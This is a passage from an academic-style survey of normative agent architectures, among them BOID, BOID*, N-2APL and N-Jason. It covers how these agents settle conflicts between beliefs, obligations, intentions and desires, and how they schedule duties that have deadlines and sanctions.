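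An obligation in BOID adds its conclusion to the set rather than acting as a filter. It keeps out a conflicting desire only if it is applied first, and a desire can keep out an obligation in the same way. Prohibitions also work this way, unlike in NoA. In the hotel example, "Do not overspend" enters as something to achieve, and whether it overrides a conflicting desire depends entirely on its place in the order.

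Giving beliefs precedence could defeat nearly every duty if the modeller ignored time, because an agent is usually obliged to bring about something that is not yet true. On Wednesday, the reviewing agent believes that the review is not done, which contradicts the conclusion "the review is done". Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre discuss an agent that believes its fence is white and wants it to be green. The belief concerns the present and the desire concerns the future, so they do not really conflict, and the agent can paint the fence. The simple version of BOID does not represent time, so the modeller has to write the dates into the statements, as in "not done on Wednesday" and "done by Friday".

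An obligation that loses to a belief also leaves no trace in the finished extension, although Broersen and colleagues note that such a conflict means a violation has occurred. Dastani, Governatori and colleagues argue for keeping the belief and the obligation separate in *Preferences of Agents in Defeasible Logic*, which presents a later rule-based design. An agent can violate an obligation that still stands, and it would have to know this to apologise or make amends.

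The extension also contains statements that are not goals. If an agent intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt, its extension contains both the visit and the pain. The 2005 paper proposes to handle this inside the components. The belief component would repeat its input in its output, but the obligation, intention and desire components would not. Expecting pain would then not make it something the agent desires or is obliged to bring about.

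### From a set of goals to an action

When there are several candidate sets, another component ranks them and passes the best one to a planner. If the planner finds no feasible plan, it receives the next best set. The chosen set becomes the agent's new intentions, which serve as prior intentions in the next round. In each pass through the outer control loop, the agent observes, calculates an extension, plans and updates the four components.

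In the 2002 account, planning uses abduction, which means reasoning back from a result to something that would explain it or bring it about. Someone who knows that birds fly and sees an animal flying may guess that it is a bird. Similarly, an agent whose goal is a cheap room, and who knows that booking a hostel leads to one, can reason back to that action. Abduction is an unreliable way to establish facts, since the flying animal could be a bat, but it is more useful in planning, where the agent needs only one action that works.

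Placing the planner last creates a difficulty that Thomason had already noticed. Suppose someone would like decaf coffee and believes she can have it only if it is available. As default rules, her desire is "I have decaf" and her belief is "if I have decaf, decaf is available". Applying the two rules in turn leads to the conclusion that decaf is available, without any evidence that it is. Giving beliefs precedence does not help, because no belief contradicts the desire.

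Obligations can mislead an agent in the same way. If the reviewing agent ought to return a review and believes it can do so only with the full text, the BOID procedure derives that the agent has the full text.

Thomason's solution is to combine goals and plans in the same logic. The logic keeps a plan only if everything in the extension follows from the plan's steps and the agent's beliefs, without relying on the agent's desires. A desire for decaf therefore has no effect unless some action, such as ordering it, would satisfy it. BOID connects goals and plans more loosely. If the planner cannot realise one set of goals, BOID moves to the next. Broersen asked in 2020 why an agent should reason about a statement if it has no plan to make it true.

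Broersen and colleagues tested the architecture with a prototype in the programming language Prolog. One version applies rules by their numerical priorities and produces a single extension. The other approximates the full architecture, using the four-letter order and going back over choices between rules in the same component to find further extensions. They used the prototype to check whether different agent types behaved as expected on short examples covering fifteen kinds of conflict, from a clash between two beliefs to one involving all four attitudes. The paper works through only two of these in detail, and the selfish agent's result in the hotel example does not match the definition. Broersen and colleagues did not measure speed or test an agent in a changing environment. They point out that many existing rule-based systems could run BOID, which would then serve mainly as a guide to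 sorting rules into components and choosing their priorities.

### BOID*: asking what a duty is for

A priority function can record that one duty outranks another, but not why. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID**, illustrate this with an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID agent helps the child if the programmer ranks "if a child is drowning, help" above "if I promised, meet my friend", but its rules contain nothing about the value of a life.

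BOID* writes obligations and desires as backward rules, which begin with a purpose:

- In order to save a life, I ought to help the child.
- In order not to break promises, I ought to meet my friend.

Beliefs and intentions can take either direction. The purposes at the top, such as saving a life, need no further justification, and the agent reasons down from them through a chain of means and conditions.

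The agent alternates between goal generation and deliberation. In goal generation, it applies its forward rules to what it observes, much as in the original BOID, but uses only beliefs and prior intentions. Since the agent has already decided to keep its promise, this step produces the goal of meeting the friend. Obligations and desires can influence the agent's goals only through the intentions that result from earlier deliberation.

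In goal deliberation, the agent builds chains of backward rules. One leads from keeping promises to meeting the friend, and depends on the promise. The other leads from saving a life to helping the child, and depends on a child drowning. The agent rejects any chain that requires something contradicting its firm beliefs, which are those that hold in every belief extension. It then compares the remaining chains by priority and keeps only the second, because saving a life ranks above keeping promises.

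As a result, the agent gains the intention "if a child is drowning, help". Since it cannot also meet the friend, its older intention to do so drops to priority 0. In BOID*, deliberation therefore turns a duty into an intention, and the next round of goal generation turns that intention into a goal.

The definitions contain a slip here. Deliberation prefers the chain with the higher number, but goal generation still applies the rule with the lowest number first, as in the 2001 paper. If the other priorities are positive, an intention with priority 0 is applied first, and the agent goes to lunch. Pandžić and colleagues clearly mean the change to lower the intention's priority, so the example works only if goal generation applies the rule with the highest number first.

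The backward rules also deal with the decaf problem. "In order to have decaf, decaf must be available" now states a condition on the goal, and the agent cannot use it to conclude that decaf is available. The agent forms the intention "if decaf is available, have decaf", which has no effect until it has some reason to believe that decaf is available. If it firmly believes that there is none, it intends not to have decaf. Backward rules would also stop the reviewing agent from inferring that it had the full text just because it owed a review.

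The programmer still has to supply the purposes and rank them. In the 2020 talk, Broersen said that the real moral source in BOID was the programmer who wrote the obligation rules, and that nobody could write a rule like "help your neighbour" for every situation. Purposes are more general than such rules, so a programmer may need fewer of them, but the drowning-child example still requires separate rules connecting each purpose to an action. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace fixed priorities with further rules for when one kind of motive outweighs another. They worked through their examples on paper and left the implementation for later.

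## Which attitude wins when they conflict?

BOID's priority function lets a programmer rank every rule separately, but programmers can't do that for situations they have not foreseen. Dastani and van der Torre therefore want designers to describe an agent by a general pattern, such as always putting obligations before desires. They call this pattern the agent's type.

### Fifteen kinds of conflict

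A conflict can arise within any one of BOID's four components or between any combination of them, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 kinds. Broersen and colleagues illustrate each kind with an everyday example, including these:

- Two obligations: I ought to be honest and I ought to be polite, but honesty would be impolite here.
- An intention and a desire: I would like to take a nap, but I intend to catch a plane.
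- An obligation and an intention: I ought to see my mother-in-law this weekend, but I already plan to go to a conference.
- A belief, an obligation and an intention: If I smoke, I ought to do so in a smoking area. I intend to smoke, but I know that this is a non-smoking area.

In the smoking example, any two of the three attitudes are compatible, and the conflict arises only when the agent considers all three together.

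Ranking the components can settle the eleven kinds of conflict that involve more than one component, but it cannot settle a conflict between honesty and politeness, because both are obligations. The programmer has to rank those two rules individually or leave the agent with two candidate sets of goals.

### Six orders that put beliefs first

BOID's four components can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the orders in which beliefs come first, which leaves 3! = 6. An agent whose intentions overrode its beliefs would still try to drive to its mother-in-law's house after learning that its car had broken down.

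Letting desires override beliefs produces wishful thinking, as with Thomason's hiker. In another of his examples, an agent would like a long holiday but believes that it cannot get time off and that without time off there will be no holiday. If it applies its beliefs first, it concludes that there will be no holiday, which blocks the desire. If it applies the desire first, it adds the holiday to its goals and then adds the belief that it has no time off. The rule that no time off means no holiday can no longer apply, because its conclusion would contradict the holiday, so the agent plans a holiday for which it believes it has no time.

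All six remaining orders are "realistic", meaning that beliefs override everything else. The 2001 and 2002 papers use the other names slightly differently. The last column shows what each agent does if it intends to go to the cinema, ought to visit its mother instead, and has no relevant desire.

| Order | Type in 2001 | Type in 2002 | Cinema or mother? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Stable, social | Stable, social | Cinema |
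| BIDO | Stable, selfish | Stable, selfish | Cinema |
| BOID | Social | Stable, social | Mother |
| BODI | Social, open-minded | Social | Mother |
| BDIO | Selfish | Selfish | Cinema |
| BDOI | Selfish, open-minded | Selfish | Mother |

The 2001 definition of a stable agent required its intentions to override both its desires and its obligations. The 2002 definition required only that intentions override desires. An open-minded agent lets both desires and obligations override its intentions.

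### Incomplete orders

A designer can leave part of the order unspecified. Dastani and van der Torre define a type as a set of constraints, such as "obligations above desires", and arrange the realistic types in a lattice, a diagram that runs from general types to specific ones. The type at the bottom requires only that beliefs come first. Each higher level adds constraints, up to the six complete orders, above which there is only contradiction. The diagram contains nineteen consistent types.

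Their opening example describes an agent with an incomplete order. The agent ought to pay off a debt, intends to attend a conference and would like a holiday, but can afford only one of them. It pays the debt. Later it is in debt again and faces the same choice, but picks the conference. Then the conference is cancelled and the agent's mother offers to pay the debt, so the agent goes on holiday. This agent ranks obligations and intentions above desires, but does not rank obligations against intentions. While all three options are open, its type rules out the holiday and leaves two sets of goals, one with the debt and one with the conference.

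Broersen and colleagues list six ways to choose among such sets:

- Choose one at random.
- Choose by beliefs first and then by desires.
- Choose the desires that cause the fewest conflicts between beliefs.
- Choose a largest or a smallest set.
- Choose the set with the most beliefs or the most desires.
- Choose the set that has the most in common with the others.

They say that all six have drawbacks, but that an agent has to choose something because it has to act. They do not spell out the drawbacks, but some are easy to see. Random choice makes the agent unpredictable, and counting desires lets three whims outweigh one important wish. They also suggest attaching gains and losses to the rules, but leave this for later research. When the sets conflict over a fact, the agent may be able to check it, for example by looking at the porch light when it has reason to believe both that the light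 is on and that it is off.

What the candidate sets have in common can be informative, but Broersen pointed out in his 2020 talk that this depends on the attitude involved. Suppose someone wants to study in Amsterdam and also wants to study in Utrecht, and housing is hard to find in both cities. Whichever they choose, they should expect trouble finding a home. Now suppose one group of economists predicts inflation, another predicts deflation, and either would probably cause a downturn. BOID treats this case like the first, although it seems much less safe to conclude that there will be a downturn, because each prediction gives a reason to doubt the other.

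### How well the types work

The last column of the table shows that the agents' names can be misleading. The stable social agent (BIOD) goes to the cinema although it ought to visit its mother, while the selfish BDOI agent gives up the film and visits her. "Social" and "selfish" describe only how an agent ranks obligations against desires, and here the obligation conflicts with an intention.

Broersen and colleagues accept this result because they think the purpose of intentions is to make behaviour stable, so an agent should keep to its plan unless it reconsiders. However, they do not specify when it should reconsider. Suppose a stable social agent decides on Wednesday to write its promised review, and a family emergency creates a new duty on Thursday. Unless it reconsiders, the agent keeps writing, because the review is already an intention and therefore outranks the new duty. BOID* addresses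 this kind of case.

Giving precedence to earlier commitments can also protect a duty. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle. In the paper's illustration, a user sends the vehicle to rescue John, and on the way it discovers Sheila. One design avoids hazardous areas and makes a detour whenever its utility formula favours one. It goes to Sheila, and John's rescue deadline passes. The formula covers only the time until Sheila is on board, so it excludes what happens to John after that. Another design also checks whether a detour would leave enough time for the assigned rescue. It fetches John first and then picks up a third victim, Max. In the simulations, this check kept the completion rate for assigned rescues high while still letting the vehicle help others.

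John and Sheila have equally strong claims, so keeping the first commitment is reasonable. The review matters much less than the emergency, but an order of components does not represent how much is at stake.

The ordinal ranking also causes trouble when obligations conflict with desires. Suppose a social agent ought to return a library book this afternoon, wants to see a doctor about chest pains, and has time for only one. It returns the book. Further reasons to want to see the doctor would make no difference, because no number of lower-ranked goals can outweigh one higher-ranked goal.

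Dastani and van der Torre propose dividing the components into smaller ones. A designer could separate serious obligations from trivial ones, do the same for desires, and rank serious desires above trivial obligations. The agent would then go to the doctor. But counting intentions, there would be five groups to rank below beliefs, with 5! = 120 possible orders instead of six. Many of these orders would be neither social nor selfish, so the types would be much less useful as short descriptions. Someone would also have to decide which obligations and desires are serious.

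A "social" agent obeys the obligations its programmer entered, whether or not they are good. Suppose an agent passes a drowning child on its way to a lunch appointment, and its programmer entered "keep appointments" as an obligation but "save drowning children" only as a desire. A social agent would go to lunch, while a selfish one would save the child.

In his 2020 talk on how to make BOID ethical, Broersen considered where better rules might come from. The agent could learn them from examples, but he thought this would lead to moral relativism, presumably because the rules would depend on whose examples the agent learned from. He preferred adding a component containing general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance. This was only a suggestion, and he did not say how the component would work. A programmer would still have to choose the principles and define them precisely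 enough for a machine to apply. Broersen also asked whether researchers might only be able to build agents for legal contexts, not ethical ones.

### Ranking individual goals

Instead of ranking whole components, an agent can rank the individual goals and actions that conflict. Sadri, Stathis and Toni take this approach in *Normative KGP Agents*, which extends KGP (knowledge, goals and plan), an existing logic-based agent model. Their agent stores its personal goals, reactions to events and obligations separately, and keeps a list of things to avoid. Before it acts, it looks for incompatible items and uses priority rules to decide which to drop. These rules can have conditions, so an obligation may outrank a personal goal in some circumstances but not in others.

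In the main example, an agent called John has £600 and plans to buy a computer for £500. He then receives a £150 parking fine. He can't afford both, since together they come to £650. If John's rules put social actions above personal ones, he drops the purchase and pays the fine. He keeps the goal of upgrading his computer and looks for another way to achieve it, such as buying a new hard disk. BOID settles conflicts before it plans, so at that stage it has no plan to drop.

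In another example, John wants to extend his house and plant a large tree. One norm requires him to tell the local authority about the extension, and another forbids him to block his neighbour's view. Sadri and colleagues suggest that he might compromise by telling the authority but planting the tree anyway. A selfish BOID agent would do the same without conditional priorities, because it adopts every duty that does not obstruct its desires. Conditional priorities are useful for finer distinctions, such as when John would give up a new computer to pay a fine but not his medicine.

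Sadri and colleagues can still describe general types of agent with a few rules. Their responsible agent puts every social goal above every personal one, and their selfish agent does the opposite. Their irresponsible agent ignores norms altogether because its store of norms is empty.

Their method works less well when the norms contradict one another. If the norms require and forbid the same action at the same time, the step that introduces duties has no solution. The agent then keeps the duties it has and adds no new ones, not even those unrelated to the contradiction. Sadri and colleagues had not yet implemented the extended model.

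### Arguing about the order

The programmer still has to set conditional priorities and decide in advance which circumstances matter. The philosopher John Horty's work on default rules suggests another approach. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that Horty distinguishes theories with a fixed ranking of rules from theories in which further reasons determine the ranking, so that it can change with the context.

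In *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals* (2008), Modgil and Luck let agents debate the ranking. They start from Phan Minh Dung's framework, in which arguments attack each other and the winners are those that can be defended against every attack. Modgil and Luck add arguments that attack other attacks. If A and B attack each other, an argument that A is preferable to B cancels B's attack on A. Another agent can then dispute that argument.

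Their example concerns an agent that is going to a conference in Hawaii and wants to stay on Waikiki beach, although a norm requires it to book a cheap hotel:

1. The agent wants the beach because it expects hot weather. Another agent cites a BBC forecast of cool weather and says that the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN, which forecasts heat. The first agent replies that CNN has the better statistical record, and wins the point. If it had lost, it would have had no reason to want the beach.
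2. A system agent argues for the cheap hotel and adds that norms outrank desires. This is the social order.
3. The first agent answers with the selfish order. It argues that this order should apply because the project has plenty of money left. Nobody challenges this, so the beach wins.
4. An enforcement agent threatens to withhold funding for a meeting in Leipzig. The first agent would still rather have the beach, and accepts the punishment.
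5. Another enforcement agent offers a laptop, which the first agent already intended to get. It accepts the offer and agrees to stay in the cheap hotel.

Modgil and Luck let an argument for a punishment attack the desire to go to the beach, but not the reverse, because the agent can go and accept the punishment. An argument for a reward and the desire attack each other, because the agent cannot both go to the beach and collect the reward.

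The debate lets an agent challenge a misapplied norm and argue for an exception that the programmer did not foresee. But it depends on preferences that the agents assert without justification. Modgil and Luck don't explain why the agent values the beach more than its funding, or why a laptop is enough to change its mind. If the agents have no argument for preferring one side, the framework leaves both options open, much as BOID does when two rules have the same priority. Modgil and Luck worked through the example on paper and said they needed to develop algorithms and rules for the dialogue before they could evaluate a prototype.

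### One list for desires, goals and intentions

BOID has separate rules for desires and intentions, and when an obligation blocks a desire, nothing replaces the desire. *The rationale behind the concept of goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) derives desires, goals and intentions from a single ranked list of acceptable outcomes. In its example, Alice's first choice for Saturday is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home.

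To see how the attitudes can come apart, suppose that Alice believes John is away and that a quarantine order forbids her to visit her parents. (The quarantine is an addition to the original example.) The list then produces four different results:

| Attitude | Definition | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Any acceptable outcome | All three |
| Goal | The outcome she likes best | Visit John |
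| Intention | The best outcome that her beliefs do not rule out | Visit her parents |
| Social intention | The best outcome that neither her beliefs nor the norms rule out | Watch a film |

"Goal" has an unusual meaning here, since Alice's goal is something she believes she cannot do. The definitions do not settle whether she acts on her intention or her social intention. Governatori and colleagues say this is up to the agent or its designer.

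Obligations can form ranked lists too. A driver ought not to cause damage, ought to pay compensation if they do, and faces foreclosure if they fail to pay. The duty to compensate depends on the agent recognising that it had the original duty and broke it. BOID's final set of goals does not record this.

Governatori and colleagues criticise BOID for using only simple criteria to settle conflicts between kinds of rule. Their own system combines the ranked lists with a ranking of individual rules and a general principle that beliefs and obligations override social intentions. They prove that an algorithm can find all of a theory's conclusions in time proportional to the theory's size, and say that most comparable systems take exponential time. The main drawback they acknowledge is the difficulty of translating ordinary-language descriptions into their logic.

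Positive duties raise another difficulty, because the norms in this system only filter the list of outcomes. If Alice owes somebody a review, and knows that writing it would leave no time for a film, her obligation can rule out the film. It does not give her a social intention to write the review unless the review is on one of her lists. Since the condition of a list may itself be an obligation, a programmer can add the review with a rule such as "If I ought to write a review, then writing it is an acceptable outcome." The obligation then produces a goal, as it does in BOID, but the programmer has to write such a rule for each duty meant to motivate the agent.

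## How does an agent choose among duties with deadlines?

The rankings described so far determine which of two conflicting motives wins, but they don't account for time. An agent may be able to fulfil two competing duties by doing them in the right order, or may not have time for two duties that don't otherwise conflict. N-2APL, the language Alechina and colleagues designed for agents like the conference reviewer, therefore treats the choice between duties as a scheduling problem. It extends 2APL, a language for programming BDI agents.

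### Goals and vetoes

When an organisation sends an N-2APL agent an obligation, the agent adds the required state to its goals, together with the deadline. The goal's priority depends on how important it is to the agent to avoid the sanction. After that, the agent handles it like any other goal and looks for a plan in its library. Each recipe there has the form

goal ← belief | plan : time

where "time" is how long the plan takes.

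An N-2APL agent stores prohibitions separately from its goals, so it never looks for a plan to satisfy them. Each prohibition has a priority, which also comes from the sanction, and the agent checks it when considering a plan for a goal. The programmer lists the expected effects of each action, and a plan violates a prohibition if the forbidden state is among the effects of its actions. The agent drops such a plan if the prohibition has the higher priority, but carries it out and accepts the sanction if the plan's goal does.

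When the two priorities are equal, the formal definition of an acceptable set of plans permits the agent to leave the plan out, but the algorithm keeps it. The algorithm also requires the agent to leave out a plan that violates a higher-ranking prohibition, while the definition only allows this.

### Building the schedule

N-2APL distinguishes plans that need the agent's undivided attention, which it calls atomic, from plans that can run alongside others. Reviewing a paper is atomic, while eating a sandwich and taking a train are not, so the agent can do both of those during a review. A non-atomic plan enters the schedule if the agent can finish it by its own deadline and no prohibition blocks it. Atomic plans have to take turns, and the agent schedules them as follows:

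1. **Sort the plans** by priority, with the highest first.
2. **Try the next plan.** The agent inserts it among the plans it has already accepted, in order of deadline.
3. **Check the result.** Every plan in the trial schedule must still finish on time, and no prohibition of higher priority may block the new one.
4. **Keep or drop the new plan.** If the check fails, the agent goes back to the schedule it had before.

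In symbols, the timing check for plan i is

now + Σ<sub>j</sub> r<sub>j</sub> ≤ d<sub>i</sub>

where d<sub>i</sub> is the plan's deadline and the sum adds the remaining times r<sub>j</sub> of plan i and all the plans before it.

Suppose that at hour 0 the reviewing agent has a family emergency and two reviews to deal with, ranked in the order shown:

| Plan | Hours needed | Due at hour | Would finish at hour | Result |
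|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 2 | 3 | 2 | Kept |
| Major review | 3 | 6 | 5 | Kept |
| Minor review | 2 | 6 | 7 | Dropped |

The agent deals with the emergency, writes the major review and accepts the sanction for missing the minor one. If the minor review is due at hour 8 instead and the priorities stay the same, the agent fulfils all three duties, because it can finish the minor review at hour 7.

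The agent uses priority to decide which plans enter the schedule and deadlines to decide the order in which it carries them out. If the minor review were due at hour 5 and the major one at hour 8, the agent would write the minor review first, from hour 2 to hour 4, and finish the major one at hour 7.

A prohibition can also change the outcome. Suppose the agent's only plan for the minor review is to upload the paper to a public summarising service, which takes one hour. In the original example this plan would finish at hour 6, just in time, but the conference forbids reviewers to disclose papers. The agent drops the plan if it ranks the sanction for disclosure above the sanction for a missing review, and uploads the paper if it ranks them the other way round.

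The agent keeps a goal even when it drops its plan for that goal. If the emergency takes one hour instead of two, the agent can return to its original two-hour plan for the minor review and finish at hour 6.

Interruptions are a bigger problem, because one atomic plan cannot pause another. Suppose the agent has spent two hours on the major review when an emergency arrives that takes two hours and must be over by hour 4. A person would deal with the emergency, return to the review and finish it at hour 5. The N-2APL agent has to drop the review plan, and starting again after the emergency would take until hour 7, an hour after the deadline. The programmer can prevent this by adding a one-hour recipe for finishing a partly written review.

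### The best set of plans and a good enough one

Ideally, an agent would commit to an optimal set of plans, which, if priorities are numbers, is the feasible set with the highest total priority. Alechina and colleagues show that finding this set is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of plans. Even the special case in which all the plans have the same deadline is equivalent to the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. The available time corresponds to the size of the bag, and each plan's length and priority correspond to an item's size and value. An agent with ten duties could check all 1,024 combinations, so the result matters mainly for agents that have many duties or must decide very quickly.

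N-2APL therefore aims for a weaker standard, a "preference-maximal" set of plans. An agent that meets this standard leaves out a plan only for one of three reasons:

- The agent could not finish the plan on time even if it did nothing else.
- The plan does not fit alongside some of the chosen plans, all of which have the same or a higher priority.
- The plan violates a prohibition of the same or a higher priority.

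The algorithm always finds such a set, in a time that grows at most with the square of the number of plans. The proof relies on the agent considering the plans from highest priority to lowest, so that a plan can be excluded only by plans that rank at least as high.

Alechina and colleagues give a case in which the weaker standard allows a poor choice. Three atomic plans have the same priority. The first is incompatible with both of the others, but the second and third are compatible with each other. The optimal set contains the second and third, but the first alone is also preference-maximal. For example, three equally important reviews might be due at hour 4, one taking four hours and the others two hours each. If the agent happens to consider the long one first, it returns one review and incurs two sanctions, instead of returning two and incurring one.

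Ties in priority cause this problem. The scheduler builds on an earlier one for AgentSpeak(RT), a language for agents that work to deadlines. In *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines*, Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan (2011) point out that if every priority is different, only one set of plans meets the standard. If all the plans have the same priority, the agent only has to fit in as many as possible, and J. Michael Moore published a fast method for that in 1968. The designers could therefore have easily avoided the mistake in the three-plan case.

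The standard also applies to plans, not directly to duties. If two recipes for the same review are applicable at once, the agent may schedule both and leave no time for something else. The programmer can prevent this by giving the recipes conditions that are never true together.

Prohibitions that end at a particular time make the problem intractable again. Suppose a conference forbids its reviewers to contact authors. If the ban is permanent, a reviewer agent only has to decide whether a plan that involves contacting an author is worth the sanction. If the ban ends at hour 4, the agent could also wait, and would have to work out how waiting affects all its other plans. Choosing plans then becomes equivalent to scheduling jobs that each have an earliest start time as well as a deadline, which is hard even when all the numbers are small. N-2APL therefore allows obligations to have deadlines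 but treats every prohibition as permanent.

Three further theorems defend restrictions on plans:

- A plan must be entirely atomic or entirely non-atomic.
- Atomic plans must be able to run at the same time as non-atomic ones.
- Actions in the outside world must be able to run in parallel.

If any one of these restrictions is removed, the agent either falls short of the standard or faces an intractable problem. The restrictions have practical drawbacks. The programmer must mark a whole plan as atomic even if only its last ten minutes need undivided attention. The scheduler also sets no limit on how many non-atomic plans can run at once, so the programmer must ensure that they do not interfere with each other.

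### Uncertain times and fixed ranks

N-2APL assumes that the agent knows exactly how long each plan will take, which is unrealistic for a task like reviewing. AgentSpeak(RT) relaxes this assumption by letting the programmer choose a confidence level α, such as 0.9. The agent then allows each plan enough time to have that probability of finishing. Greater confidence requires more time, so a cautious agent takes on fewer duties. If the major review usually takes three hours, but the agent needs to allow four and a half to be 95% confident, it would finish at hour 6.5 after the emergency, so the agent would drop a duty that it would probably have fulfilled.

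Even an accurate estimate cannot guarantee success, because more important work may arrive later. Vikhorev and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent completes an intention of priority j as

E<sub>j</sub> = F<sub>j</sub> × (1 − U<sub>j</sub>) × α

where F<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the intention fits into the schedule when it arrives, and U<sub>j</sub> is the probability that higher-priority work later pushes it out. If F<sub>j</sub> is 0.9, U<sub>j</sub> is 0.2 and α is 0.9, the agent completes such intentions about 65% of the time. In a busy environment, it might hardly ever get to its minor duties.

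N-2APL also ranks goals ordinally, as BOID does, so a major review that takes six hours can displace three minor reviews that take two hours each. Alechina and colleagues argue that it may only be possible to rank the sanctions, not to compare them more precisely. An agent may know that being late for a major conference is worse than being late for a workshop, but not whether it is as bad as being late for two workshops.

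The algorithm would run just as fast with numerical priorities, because it only compares two priorities to see which is larger. But its results could be far from the best available. If the major review were worth 10 points and each of the three minor ones 9, the agent would still choose the major review for 10 points over the minor ones for 27.

The same feature affects prohibitions. The scheduler compares a plan only with the highest-ranking prohibition the plan violates, so violating lower-ranked ones as well makes no difference. Violating the same prohibition repeatedly also makes no difference, even though the organisation imposes a sanction each time.

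### Connecting the agent to an organisation

The 2012 paper describes how the agent decides and assumes an organisation that issues the norms. A year later, *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, presented the first implementation of N-2APL and connected it to 2OPL, a language for programming such organisations. The agents and the organisation communicate through a tuple space, a shared store where programs can post entries, read them and be notified of new ones.

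The organisation reads the current facts from the store. When a norm's condition becomes true, the organisation posts the resulting obligation or prohibition, and the agent concerned receives a notification. The organisation also checks for missed deadlines and forbidden states, and imposes sanctions by changing the facts.

The demonstration used GeoSense, a game in which pursuers search for a truck carrying radioactive waste. People normally play it outdoors with smartphones, but in this version all the players were software agents. When a coordinator marks a place on the map for a pursuer, the pursuer must take a radiation reading there within 15 seconds or lose 300 points. The truck loses 500 points for entering a forbidden area. Its program contains these priorities, with 3 the most important:

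| Item | Priority |
|---|---|
| Reach square (2,2) within two minutes | 3 |
| Avoid losing 500 points | 4 |
| Drop part of the load within one minute | 5 |

The truck will enter the forbidden area if that is the only way to reach the square, but not to drop its load. Dybalova and colleagues used the game to show that the parts could work together. They did not measure how well the agents played or how often they complied.

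In this version, the programmer assigns priorities to the agent's own goals and to sanctions, so two duties with the same sanction have the same priority. If two conferences penalize late reviewers 300 points, the agent cannot treat one review as more important, even if an author's career depends on it.

### When a violation goes unpunished

Alechina and colleagues state in a footnote that their agent is motivated by avoiding sanctions and does not need to regard the obligation itself as desirable. This raises the question of what the agent does when no sanction applies.

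If the agent does not mind the sanction, the obligation enters its goals with the lowest priority. The agent will still fulfil it if it has time, because the scheduler keeps every plan that fits and does not count effort against it. It will drop the plan as soon as something more important needs the time. A prohibition with an equally unimportant sanction, however, has no effect, because the algorithm allows any plan whose priority is at least as high as the prohibition's.

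An N-2APL agent treats a serious sanction as certain even when nobody is likely to notice the violation, because N-2APL does not represent the probability of detection. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design by Fagundes and others whose agents do consider the chance of getting caught. In *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, an agent violates a norm when it expects a greater reward from doing so than from complying. For such an agent, a penalty of 10 with a 20% chance of detection counts as an expected loss of 2.

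Sanctions also give the agent no reason to fulfil a duty late. Once it cannot meet the deadline, it will incur the sanction whatever it does, so N-2APL drops the plan. A conference chair would usually prefer a review that arrives an hour late to none. The organisation would have to issue a second obligation, with its own deadline and sanction, to give the agent a reason to finish.

If agents comply only to avoid sanctions, the organisation has to make those sanctions large enough to deter them. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, study a system that adjusts its sanctions as it runs. In one example, 60% of the agents are willing to pay up to 2 to violate a norm, 30% up to 3, and 10% nothing. A sanction of 2 leaves 90% of them with a reason to violate it, a sanction of 3 leaves 30%, and a sanction of 4 leaves none.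 The paper says that a sanction equal to the largest amount anyone will pay is enough, but by its own definition an agent willing to pay 3 still has a reason to violate the norm when the sanction is 3. The method needs some knowledge of what the agents are willing to pay, and Dell'Anna and colleagues tested it only in a traffic simulator.

Larger sanctions can also punish the wrong agents. In N-2APL the sanction is part of the norm, so the reviewer who deals with a family emergency goes on the blacklist like any other late reviewer. Yan and colleagues propose a language with separate rules for sanctions, so a sanction can depend on the circumstances. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task and receives a fine if she fails, unless she has an emergency. Bob then has a duty to collect the fine, and the system removes him if he does not.

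Another approach gives the agent a reason to comply that does not depend on punishment. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, argue that internalising norms needs fewer resources and is more reliable than social control. The N-2APL scheduler would not need to change, because it uses priorities regardless of their source. A programmer could base an obligation's priority on how much the review matters to its author and the conference, and the agent would then give it the same weight whether or not anyone enforced it. Someone would still have to choose that priority, and the scheduler could not check whether it was a good choice.

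### Duties the programmer did not foresee

An N-2APL agent adds every obligation it receives to its goals, but it can fulfil one only if it has a plan that achieves the required state. Many other BDI programs ignore any norm for which they have no specially written plan. *N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) extends Jason, a widely used BDI language, so that agents can respond to such norms. An N-Jason agent first looks for a plan written for the obligation itself. If it finds none, it extracts the required action from the obligation and checks whether it already has a plan for that action.

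Their example is a robot that serves beer in a pub. A fire alarm goes off, and an institution sends the robot the obligation

obl(at(0,0), 115, 100)

which means "be at position (0,0), the exit, by time 115, with priority 100". The robot's program contains nothing about fire alarms, but it does contain a five-unit plan for moving to any position. The robot adopts this plan with the deadline and priority from the obligation. Since its orders for beer have priorities of 10 and 20 and later deadlines, it goes to the exit before it serves the next customer.

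In their example, Lee and colleagues have the robot drop one of its three initial orders because it supposedly cannot deliver the beer in time. But each delivery takes 10 units from time 100, and the deadlines are 115, 130 and 130, so by the algorithm's rule the robot could complete all three. The norm also requires only that the robot reach the exit. Once it does, the obligation ends, and the robot would go back into the building to deliver the next order in its schedule. The institution could prevent this by also forbidding it to re-enter.

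In N-2APL, the agent's programmer decides how much each sanction matters, whereas in N-Jason each obligation arrives with a priority set by whoever issues the norm. This works well for a fire alarm, because the programmer never had the chance to rank it. But an institution that gave every request a priority of 100 could override nearly everything the robot was doing, unless the programmer added a rule to limit or reinterpret the priorities.

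N-Jason and N-2APL also treat prohibitions and parallel plans differently. An N-Jason agent can violate a prohibition only for an intention with strictly higher priority than the prohibition. Jason carries out one step at a time, so N-Jason cannot run plans in parallel as N-2APL does, and it schedules them all in a single queue.

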